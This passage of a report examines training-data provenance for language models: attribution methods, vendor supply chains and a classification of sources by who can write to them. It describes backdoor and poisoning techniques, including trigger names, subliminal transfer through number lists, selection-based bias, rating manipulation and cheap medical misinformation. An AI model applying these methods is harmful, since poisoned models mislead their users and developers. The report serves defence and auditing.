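Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus of 160 billion tokens, split into 365 million pieces. The computation needed grows in proportion to both model size and corpus size, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 4,700 times as much.

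MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, estimates what would happen if a document had not been in the training data. Give each document i a weight wᵢ, where 1 means the document is present and 0 means it is absent. Let f_q(w) be the trained model's *loss* on a query, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The predicted change in loss from removing document i is

Δᵢ ≈ −∂f_q/∂wᵢ

with the derivative taken when every weight is 1. For example, if the derivative is −0.003, removing the document should raise the loss by about 0.003. Each derivative has to account for every later step of training, because an early document changes how the model responds to the documents after it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the full list of derivatives the "metagradient" and reports that these predictions match the real effect of removing data almost perfectly.

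This accuracy takes a lot of compute. Computing one metagradient takes about as much as training the model, and *MAGIC* (2025) notes that each test query needs its own forward and backward pass through training. The largest models in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the technique behind MAGIC, had 2 billion parameters. Anyone using the technique must also be able to repeat the training run exactly, with the same documents in the same order. For a commercial model, only the developer can do that.

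TrackStar needs only the model's parameters and some documents to compare, so outsiders can use it on any model whose parameters are public. But TrackStar scores any text, whether or not the model was trained on it, so an outsider who gets a high score still has to show that the document was in the corpus.

Both methods may also identify the wrong people when someone has planted a backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 documents where 250 would have been enough, removing any single one would change very little, so each might get a low score. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the clean number lists made the name Michael a trigger. A method that estimates the effect of removing each document could therefore count the innocent people who wrote those lists among the causes.

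Even a correct result identifies a document rather than an author. To find the author, an investigator still needs the records from collection.

### The volunteers who edited Wikipedia

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used both methods to find out whether the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had changed language models by editing Wikipedia. This loose group of volunteers adds sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. Their edits follow Wikipedia's rules, so this is not data poisoning. The researchers are affiliated with animal-welfare research organisations, and Gnauck is listed under the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

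The researchers used revision histories to isolate 125 edits on 115 pages. These histories record which account made each edit, but not whether the accounts belong to one campaign. The group gave the researchers its own editing records, which an auditor starting from a chatbot's answer would not have had.

The TrackStar test used 36 sections that the volunteers had edited, each paired with another section of the same article, such as one on the company's finances. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, was then asked 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people. The table shows how often an edited section appeared among the highest-scoring ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

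| Sections counted | Animal-welfare questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The TrackStar results don't show that the edits measurably shape how models handle these topics, although Brazilek and colleagues conclude that they do. The method ranked only these 72 sections, not the model's training corpus, and the paper doesn't establish that Llama had trained on the edited versions. The edited sections are about animal welfare, while the others are about subjects like store locations. A question about a supermarket's animal-welfare policy should match the edited sections better, whoever wrote them. A simple keyword search would probably favour them too.

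For MAGIC, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 texts: 118 sections from the volunteers' edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the training with the documents in five different orders. Each time, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions were all edited sections, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions.

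Here the model certainly trained on the edits, because the researchers had just fine-tuned it on them. But the control texts were now unrelated to animal welfare, so the topic could explain the result even more easily. The researchers chose unrelated text because earlier versions of the same articles would have overlapped with the edits and made the difference less clear. A test of the edits needs that overlap, though, because if older text on the same subject had the same influence, the volunteers' contribution would be small. The paper acknowledges that animal-welfare text by other writers could help separate the volunteers' framing from the topic.

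The paper also states that the edits had no effect on the general questions, but its MAGIC results show a small effect on them, which was statistically significant in four of the five training orders.

A third experiment fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edited sections and another on the control texts. The table shows each copy's perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | On animal-welfare text | On control text |
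|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the control texts | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The copy trained on the edits predicted animal-welfare text 29% better than the original model did, and the copy trained on the random passages predicted control text 26% better. Each copy improved on the kind of text it had trained on, and the volunteers' text had no special effect. The abstract calls the animal-welfare text "held-out", meaning not used in training, but the methods section doesn't describe a separate test set, so the copies may have been tested on the same passages they had trained on.

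All these experiments measured how well a model predicts text or how its gradients line up. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot tells its users.

They nevertheless argue that the edits have already changed the largest commercial models. They estimate that the effect there is only two to five times weaker than in their experiments, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But the edits made up half the documents in their fine-tuning. If each of the 118 sections has 300 tokens and a developer counts each token nine times, the edits come to about 320,000 of 15 trillion training tokens, or 0.000002%, which is more than 20 million times smaller than their share in the fine-tuning.

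The researchers add that news reports and campaigners' websites repeat the same facts, which would strengthen the facts' effect on a model. This may be true, but the repetition also makes the volunteers' own contribution harder to prove, because a model could have learned those facts without Wikipedia.

The edits may still affect a model's answers on subjects about which little else has been written, such as one supermarket's policy on eggs. To test this, someone could train two models the same way on corpora that differ only in the 125 edits, then ask both the same questions. This would be affordable with a small model and an open corpus, and it would show what the volunteers had changed without requiring attribution.

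## What remains unknown about data that comes from a vendor?

When a developer buys a dataset, the contract identifies the seller but doesn't have to identify the people who wrote the text. Even if the buyer hashes every file on arrival, they may still not know how many strangers could have changed it beforehand. The NSA warns that bad third-party data can harm both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one.

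### From collector to buyer

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on 10,000 questions and answers about home repair that it ordered from an aggregator, a firm that combines data from several suppliers.

| Who | What they do | What the next firm may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Copies 40,000 questions from a forum | That anyone could post there without review, and the date of the copy |
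| Subcontractor | Hires freelancers to write answers, and passes a third of the work to another firm | That the other firm exists |
| Annotator | Writes most of the answers and pastes the rest from a chatbot | Which answers came from a model, and from which model |
| Aggregator | Adds licensed repair manuals and ratings from the users of an app, then keeps the 10,000 best items | Where each item came from, and what "best" meant |
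| Buyer | Receives one file and an invoice | |

Only the annotator has perhaps broken a rule. Everyone else can lose the information simply by leaving a column out of a spreadsheet.

The file now contains five kinds of data. For each kind, the party named in the paperwork is different from the party that wrote the content.

| Kind of data | Whom the paperwork identifies | Who could have written it |
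|---|---|---|
| Scraped | The collector | The site's owner, its visitors, and anyone who bought the domain after it lapsed |
| Licensed | The rights holder | Everyone who contributed to the rights holder's collection |
| Commissioned | The firm that took the order | Its annotators, their supervisors, and anyone who can edit their instructions |
| Machine-generated | The firm that ran the model | Whoever wrote the prompt, trained the model, or wrote the documents it used |
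| Collected from users | The app's owner | Anyone with an account |

Under the low-water-mark rule, the whole file ranks no higher than the forum, unless the aggregator kept a label on each item.

### How often the lineage is already lost

Vendors' records are private, so outsiders can't measure how often they lose track of their sources. Public datasets give some idea. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. They did much of the work by hand:

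1. They gathered every licence statement about a dataset from GitHub, Hugging Face, the catalogue Papers with Code, and the dataset's own paper.
2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself, not just to the code published with it.
3. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit, or require the same licence for anything derived from the data. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.
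4. To find the original sources of the text, volunteers went through about 500 academic papers.

They then compared their results with what the three websites displayed.

| Website | No licence listed | Listed too permissively, by the audit's count | Stated a licence that was too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 9% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 16% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 2% |

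After the manual review, only about 30% of the datasets still had no known licence. So in many cases the licence information existed but had not been passed on with the data.

The last column is recalculated from the audit's own counts. The audit also counts a listing as too permissive if the website lists no licence and the reviewers found a restrictive one, even though that listing is only missing information. Similarly, Mahari and colleagues report that about two-thirds of Hugging Face's listings fell into the wrong category, but in about three-quarters of those cases Hugging Face listed no licence.

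These errors are evidence of lost lineage, not of tampering. According to Mahari and colleagues, people who upload a dataset often mistake the licence on the accompanying code for a licence on the data. This mistake doesn't change the text. But people have a stronger legal reason to record a dataset's licence than any other fact about it. If the licence is lost this often, information about who could edit the original website probably is too.

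The reviewers could name many of the original sources. Wikipedia supplied text for nearly 15% of the datasets and Reddit for 6%. For another 7%, the source was an undisclosed set of web pages, so nobody can work out who could write to them. Mahari and colleagues note that the original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging.

The 2023 audit covers published datasets, most of which come with a paper explaining how the makers built them. It doesn't give an error rate for vendors. A vendor may keep better records because it has customers to satisfy, but those customers usually have no paper to check the records against.

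### Three cases with unexpected writers

In a case from 2023 and 2024, the training data for Adobe's image generator Firefly unexpectedly included the output of other AI models. Adobe described Firefly as "commercially safe" because it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that the training data also included AI-generated images, some from competitors such as Midjourney.

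According to The Decoder, the AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data and came through Adobe Stock, where contributors had been uploading and selling them. MarketBeat (2024) reported that contributors had to say that an image was AI-generated but not which generator they had used. Shibu reported in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe also paid these contributors a bonus for the use of their work. Adobe therefore knew whom to pay for each image but did not necessarily know which generator had made it.

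Adobe replied that it moderates every stock image, checking for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'*. Those checks are about whether Adobe may lawfully use a picture, and a picture can pass them no matter who made it. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, thought the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, and said Adobe didn't have to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). None of these reports suggests that anyone planted images to change how Firefly behaves.

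Adobe now publishes more about its training data. For Firefly Image Model 5, it states that it used synthetic images from one of its own models, which it names, and that it crawled Flickr. Flickr's users can put a free licence on their photographs, so this fits Adobe's claim to train only on licensed and public-domain content. But anyone can open a Flickr account, and a licence doesn't reduce the number of people who can write to the site.

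The disclosure is less specific for purchased data. In the summary for Firefly Video Model 2, which came out in the EU in August 2026, Adobe describes the sellers of some of its image and video datasets as licensors who meet its commercial licensing requirements. This description covers the terms of sale but doesn't identify who shot the images and videos. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly*, an outside assessment of Adobe's disclosures, still rates the disclosures as generally high in quality.

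The second case concerns Scale AI, a company that organises human annotation for AI developers. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had left project documents publicly accessible, some of them open to editing. Editing such a document could matter more than editing a piece of data. If it contains instructions for annotators, a stranger who changes one line could influence hundreds of answers, all written by authorised people using their own accounts. This would be an indirect attack in Biba's sense. However, the open access does not show that anybody changed the documents.

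The third case was a break-in at Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data and works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor told those experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. The intruder got in through malware that someone had inserted into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models. Anyone able to change LiteLLM could therefore reach Mercor's systems.

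The thieves reportedly took four terabytes of material, including source code, database records, and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Alger, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, 2026). Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

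All of this shows that the intruder read data. Mercor's letter doesn't mention whether the intruder changed any, but that omission is weak evidence either way, because the letter is about the experts' personal information. To check for changes, a customer who received and hashed a dataset before 24 March can compare it with the copy Mercor holds now. A customer who first received a dataset after 30 March has no earlier copy and depends on Mercor's backups and logs.

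### When a model wrote the data

A model that generates training data can write to that data, and anyone who can influence the model can do so indirectly. Model-generated data is common. In the 2023 audit, 12.3% of the licences that Mahari and colleagues recorded were OpenAI's terms of use, which apply to text that OpenAI's models generate. Among datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, 45.5% were synthetic.

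A buyer might hope to find bad synthetic data by reading it. Research on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, shows that this can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction such as to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
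3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left. The student never receives the instruction.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Others have since found it for more animals, for trees and bands, and in Google's Gemma 3, though Nief and colleagues did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that process both images and text can pass on preferences for animals and faces in a similar way. (The experiment in which Clarke and colleagues planted a habit of answering in German also used lists of numbers.)

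Whether the effect appears depends heavily on how the buyer trains. Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the new table is

W + (α/r) B A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the *rank*. For a table with 4,000 rows and columns, an addition of rank 1 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

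Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. They concluded that the transfer was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, arguing that lower ranks need larger training steps. Once they adjusted the step size for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trainable.

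Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more examples than LoRA. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. These results matter to buyers because small adapters and large datasets are both standard choices. Feng and colleagues suspect that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way for a student to fit the numbers, and that methods favouring simple solutions therefore strengthen the transfer.

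Testing the trained model may not reveal the problem either. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's normal instruction. Feng and colleagues add that direct questions can miss most of the transfer, since some student models answer them normally but mention the animal in an unrelated story.

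### Why the generator's name matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the transfer through numbers requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, the pretrained model that both started from. Feng and colleagues got it to work across different base models, but only weakly.

A variant called *phantom transfer* passes more easily between models. The teacher answers ordinary requests while favouring something such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to that preference. Later investigations found that the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often spot by reading. Several researchers think these traces explain why the preference can pass to an unrelated model, though they still disagree about the mechanism.

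If these findings are right, a buyer who knows which model generated the data knows which check to use. Data from an unrelated model can probably pass on a strong preference only if the text contains some trace of it, so careful reading may help. If the generator shares a base model with the buyer's model, reading may find nothing, and it would be safer to have another model regenerate the data. When the vendor doesn't name the generator, the buyer can't tell which case applies.

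A vendor and its customer may well use the same base model, since vendors that want to generate text cheaply often choose popular open models, and many of their customers fine-tune the same ones. A company that pretrains its own model has less to worry about, unless the vendor or its annotators used that company's chatbot to write the data.

These experiments show that a dataset can influence a model in ways unrelated to the apparent subject of its text. Finding nothing wrong in a sample is therefore weaker evidence of safety for synthetic data than for other kinds. The experiments don't show that ordinary synthetic data is dangerous, because the preferences they transferred were harmless and the researchers had deliberately given them to the teacher models.

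### Choosing the data as a way of writing it

An aggregator can influence a model without generating or editing any text. A method called *logit-linear selection*, which Feng and colleagues tested, starts from an existing preference dataset. Each item contains a question p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. If s is an instruction that gives a model some bias, the item's score is

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

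where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer when it has the instruction, and the second how strongly it does so anyway. Suppose the model normally finds the two answers equally likely but finds the preferred one twice as likely with the instruction. The score is then log 2 − log 1, or about 0.69.

The selector keeps the items with the highest scores and trains a model on them. In some of Feng and colleagues' tests, the model picked up the bias, although nobody had written any of the items for that purpose and the model never received the instruction. In other tests it did not, for example when the training did too little to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

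If a vendor selects items from a public dataset without editing them, every item it keeps will match its original hash. A buyer who compared the vendor's file with the public dataset would find only omissions, and every vendor leaves items out for ordinary reasons of quality. Whoever chooses the items therefore belongs in the writer population, and a useful record of changes has to include what the vendor removed and the rule it used.

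### What users can plant with their votes

Many chatbots let users rate answers, and companies may use the ratings to train later versions. When they do, users have a form of write access, even though they can only approve or reject answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker sends requests that make the model produce a true statement about half the time and a false one the rest of the time, then gives a positive rating only to the false ones. Training on the ratings makes the false statement more likely.

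The researchers simulated these ratings and mixed them with a public collection of ordinary feedback, mainly using a model with 7 billion parameters. In most tests, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Little effect |
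| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure computer code | – | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions offered two options, so 51% is about what a model would score by guessing. The rise from 5% is still large, but it looks more like lost knowledge than a firm false belief. When asked what the animal was without being given options, the model usually returned to its original answer. Even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

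The result for code is more worrying because it appeared in the model's free-form answers. The attack made the model write code that switched off a security check when connecting to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than planting a new fact.

As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The effect was much weaker with a different method for learning from preferences, where the model made the false choice in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The researchers nonetheless call these results comparable to their main ones.

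The attack through user ratings was not tested on a real product, and companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't observe. NSA recommends handling user feedback with the same security standards as other training data. To follow that advice, a buyer of a vendor's dataset has to know whether users' votes influenced which answers the vendor kept. A set of "highly rated conversations" may come from a chatbot that let every user vote.

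### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer can write some of the missing information into the contract. Each demand covers a different gap.

| Demand | What it would reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | The websites, libraries and models behind the data, and so most of the writer population | Sources that a subcontractor never reported |
| List of subcontractors | Which firms' staff could change the data | The individual annotators and the tools they used |
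| Change log | Who edited, added or removed items, and when | Anything that happened before the log began |
| Warranty | Who pays if a stated fact turns out to be false | Anything the vendor doesn't know |
| Right to audit | Whatever the vendor's own records contain | Anything the vendor didn't record |
| Sample | Quality, style and obvious poison | Rare poison, and influence that readers can't detect |

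A list of sources is the most useful of these for working out who could write to the data, if it includes the models that generated any of the text and the date of each copy. The list of subcontractors helps to check it, because a source list with no entries from one of them is probably incomplete.

A warranty doesn't show the buyer who could write to the data, but it gives the vendor a reason to find out. The strength of that reason depends largely on the wording. NSA suggests that buyers consider asking for a formal certificate that the vendor's systems are free from *known* compromised data, but a vendor that never looked for any could honestly sign that. A vendor takes a greater risk if it promises that it has named every source and every generating model, since a single counterexample would prove it wrong. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue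 Joint Guidance* (2025), reads the same guidance as advising buyers to make vendors verify the integrity and lawful sourcing of their data. A warranty also pays out only after someone has traced the harm to the dataset, which is difficult with current attribution methods.

Samples reassure buyers more than they should. If k of a dataset's N items are poisoned and the buyer reads n of them at random, the chance of reading at least one poisoned item is about

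1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 items in a million are poisoned, a buyer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. To have a 95% chance of catching one, the buyer would have to read about 12,000 and recognise the poison on sight. Reading more items won't help if the poison consists of number lists generated by a biased teacher model. These probabilities also assume a random sample, so they don't apply if the vendor picks the items.

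Vendors have reasons to refuse some of these demands. A good list of sources is part of what a vendor sells, and a customer who has it could go to the sources directly. A list of annotators contains personal information, which can be stolen from a company that stores it, as the theft at Mercor shows. A list of websites could show an attacker where to plant text before the next collection. Other reasons are less respectable, and Mahari and colleagues think that developers avoid acknowledging where their data came from partly because doing so takes a lot of work and partly because copyright holders are paying closer attention.

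A buyer who mainly wants to know who can write to a source can avoid most of these objections by asking for the source's class, which reveals much less than its name. A vendor could label each item with a description such as "public forum, no review before posting" or "written by a paid annotator, checked by a second", and add the base model of any generator, without naming its websites or workers.

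An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could pick items at random and compare their labels with the vendor's records. This takes far less work than searching for poisoned data, because wrong labels are likely to be much more common. If 5% of the labels were wrong, checking 60 items would turn up at least one error about 95% of the time. The auditor would still depend on the vendor's records. Where a subcontractor never passed on its sources, the only accurate label is "unknown".

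## How is a source assigned to a class, and what follows from the class?

A label such as "public forum, no review before posting" is only useful if two people would give the same source the same label. Medical researchers published a simple classification of this kind, and some of its results depend heavily on how they defined the categories.

### Stable and vulnerable parts of The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided The Pile, a popular public training corpus, into "stable" and "vulnerable" parts. A part was vulnerable if its content did not have to pass well-organised human moderation, such as peer review, expert verification or government vetting, at the time it was collected.

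| Category | Parts of The Pile |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable (7) | Common Crawl, OpenWebText, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, OpenSubtitles, YouTube subtitles |
| Stable (15) | PubMed Abstracts, PubMed Central, US health grant applications, arXiv, PhilPapers, legal opinions, patent backgrounds, European Parliament documents, Project Gutenberg, Books3, BookCorpus2, Wikipedia, DeepMind's mathematics questions, Enron's emails, Ubuntu chat logs |

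Most of the medical concepts in The Pile came from the two PubMed collections. The vulnerable parts supplied 27.4% of them, according to a summary of the study that the company Amplyfi wrote.

This classification sorts sources by how they are moderated rather than by who can write to them. Wikipedia counts as stable because its editors have a reputation for removing bad edits, even though people can edit it without registering. Alber and colleagues themselves warn that a well-timed edit, or vandalism of an article few people read, could still get through.

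Some of the other decisions are hard to reconcile. Books3, which came from a file-sharing site where users voted on uploads, counts as stable, but OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had voted for, counts as vulnerable. The main difference seems to be that the file-sharing site usually admitted people by invitation, which limited who could write to it. The reason for counting Project Gutenberg as stable, that nobody can corrupt a book more than a century old, applies only to printed books. People who transcribe the books or run the website can change the digital copies.

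Two categories don't distinguish a source that is stable because few people can write to it from one that is stable because many people check what others write. An attacker can get around restricted access with a stolen password, and can get around review by timing an edit so that the data is collected before anyone catches it.

### What 0.001% of medical misinformation did

To test how medical misinformation affects a model, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, and mixed them into the training data. According to TechSpot, the articles covered topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In the first experiments, the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens, and the models had 1.3 billion parameters. These models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

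The researchers then lowered the dose. The smallest one that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 104.7 billion tokens. That is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles, so 1,700 would have cost under $4.

TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. It doesn't give the rate for a clean model, so this number doesn't show how much of the error the poison caused.

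Alber and colleagues found that poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. They also tried three repairs:

- They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers.
- They gave the model the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts with each question.
- They fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

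None of these significantly reduced the harm. But the models had not been instruction-tuned, so they may have been unable to use the instruction or the abstracts properly. The researchers acknowledge that a tuned model might respond differently.

The researchers put the false articles straight into the training batches, so the experiment shows what such articles can do after they reach a model but doesn't test the division into stable and vulnerable parts. Whether more false articles would have arrived through Common Crawl than through PubMed depends on inclusion probabilities that the study did not measure.

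The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of false text in the training data. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 1,700 might be enough for Llama 2 as well. These attacks had no trigger and concerned subjects that many other people have written about, so the share may well matter more than it does for a backdoor.

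### Other ways to sort

Two recent surveys of provenance research organise the field differently. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) separates direct evidence, which comes from the raw data that goes into a model, from indirect evidence, which comes from work with the model itself, and notes that some studies use both. Pang et al. (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, sort methods by what they trace: the model that produced a text, the part of the model responsible, the training data, or the outside documents the model used. Either scheme could help an investigator choose a tracing method, but their main categories don't distinguish a text that one editor controls from one that anyone can change.

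Graf and colleagues come closer with their proposal for *provenance-aware filtering*. A developer would flag pages where people can post without an account, or give those pages less weight in training. This amounts to a write-access classification with two classes.

### A procedure for assigning a class

The following procedure is an illustration, not a published standard. It combines inputs using Biba's low-water-mark rule, and its questions come from the weaknesses that Carlini, Graf, Lanyado and others measured. The seven classes and their order are new, and an organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

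1. List every way to change the text, in the original source and in every copy. For a blog post, these include the owner's login, the comment form, the purchase of the domain if it lapses, and access to the crawl archive or the developer's storage.
2. For each way, name everyone who could use it, whether or not they are supposed to.
3. For each way, record whether anyone checks the writer's identity, what a change costs, whether anyone reviews it before publication, how long a bad change usually lasts, and who can alter the copy after capture.
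4. Give each way a class from the table, and give the text the lowest class among them.

| Class | Who can write | Example | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | A vendor's file with no list of sources | Possibly nothing |
| 1 | Anyone, without an account | An open comment form, most of Wikipedia | An internet connection |
| 2 | Anyone who opens an account | A public forum, a code host | An account, which is often free |
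| 3 | Whoever owns the domain | A blog, a shop's website | The owner's password, or the domain after it lapses |
| 4 | Contributors whose work someone reviews first | A peer-reviewed journal | A text that gets past the reviewer |
| 5 | Named staff | A company's own manuals | A job there, or a stolen password |
| 6 | Nobody any longer | A signed, fixed archive of staff documents | The signing key, or access before the signing |

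"Unknown" ranks lowest even though many unknown sources are probably better than an open comment form. If it ranked higher, a vendor with a bad source could improve its label by leaving the source out. The same rule applies to a single missing answer. If nobody knows whether a blog's owner reviews comments before they appear, the classifier should assume the owner does not.

Review before publication can move a source to class 4 only if the reviewer might reject the kind of text an attacker would submit. Alber and colleagues count arXiv, where scientists post papers, as stable because moderators screen submissions for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism. A plausible paper with false results could pass all three checks, so arXiv probably belongs in class 2. A journal whose reviewers examine the results belongs in class 4.

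A signature does not raise a text's class, because it protects the text only from changes made after signing. A signed copy of the web keeps the class of the original pages, and an archive reaches class 6 only if everything in it came from named staff.

The order of classes 2 and 3 is debatable. Unlike a forum account, a domain costs money, but its buyer controls every page on it, and Carlini and colleagues found that lapsed domains can be cheap. An organisation that cares mostly about an attacker's costs might put lapsed domains below forums.

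### Why the record has to stay with the class

Two sources in the same class can carry very different risks, so the answers from the third step should be kept with the label. The table compares an ordinary Wikipedia article with a comment on a WordPress blog.

| Question | Wikipedia article | WordPress comment |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone check identity? | Usually not | Not on about a fifth of pages with comments |
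| What does a change cost? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Does anyone review it first? | Usually not | Depends on the owner's settings |
| How long does a bad change last? | Usually minutes, though about a tenth of the edits that editors reverse last longer than a day | Unknown, and perhaps permanently |
| Who can alter the copy later? | Anyone with write access to the snapshot or the developer's copy | Anyone with write access to the crawl archive or the developer's copy |

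Wikipedia and a blog's comment section are both in class 1 if the blog lets people post without an account. But Wikipedia's editors will probably remove a bad edit, while many blog owners may never notice a bad comment. So Alber and colleagues could reasonably call Wikipedia stable, even though a classification by write access puts it near the bottom.

Software could make a first guess at a page's class from its comment system. In the crawl data that Graf and colleagues counted, 21% of WordPress pages with comments let people post without an account, compared with 5% of pages that used Disqus and 2% that used phpBB. A crawler can recognise these systems in the page's code, but it can't always detect protections that run on the website's server, so a page may look more open than it is.

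### Six sources in an invented corpus

Larkfield is an invented company that trains a gardening chatbot on 100,000 documents from six sources. Suppose one attacker tries every way in and wants to plant the same backdoor through all of them. For each way in, the expected number of poisoned documents is the number of attempts multiplied by the inclusion probability:

E = Σ aᵢpᵢ

| Source (documents) | Way in | Class | Attempts | Inclusion probability | Expected poisoned documents |
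|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening blogs (50,000) | Comments | 1 | 6,000 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Gardening blogs | Lapsed domains | 3 | 300 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Wiki snapshot (10,000) | Edits | 1 | 100 | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| Seed-swapping forum (15,000) | Posts | 2 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Botany journal (4,000) | Submitted papers | 4 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Larkfield's manuals (1,000) | A stolen password | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 |
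| Vendor's file (20,000) | Unknown | 0 | ? | ? | ? |

Only two of the probabilities have any basis in measurement. The wiki figure is the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for well-timed edits. The comment figure is 0.5 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.02, where 0.5 is the assumed share of comments that get past the blogs' spam filters and the other two factors are survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured. All the other numbers, including the numbers of attempts, are invented.

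The known sources add up to 212.5 poisoned documents, which is below the 250 that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But 38 poisoned documents in the vendor's file, or 0.19% of it, would push the total past 250, and Larkfield has no way to estimate whether they are there. Leaving the vendor out of the sum would mean assuming that the source Larkfield knows least about contains no poisoned documents.

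The result is also sensitive to guesses about the other sources. If the inclusion probability for comments were 0.03 instead of 0.02, comments would supply 180 poisoned documents and the total would be 272.5. The attacker can also choose how often to try. At a probability of 0.02, about 12,500 comments would supply 250 poisoned documents without any other source.

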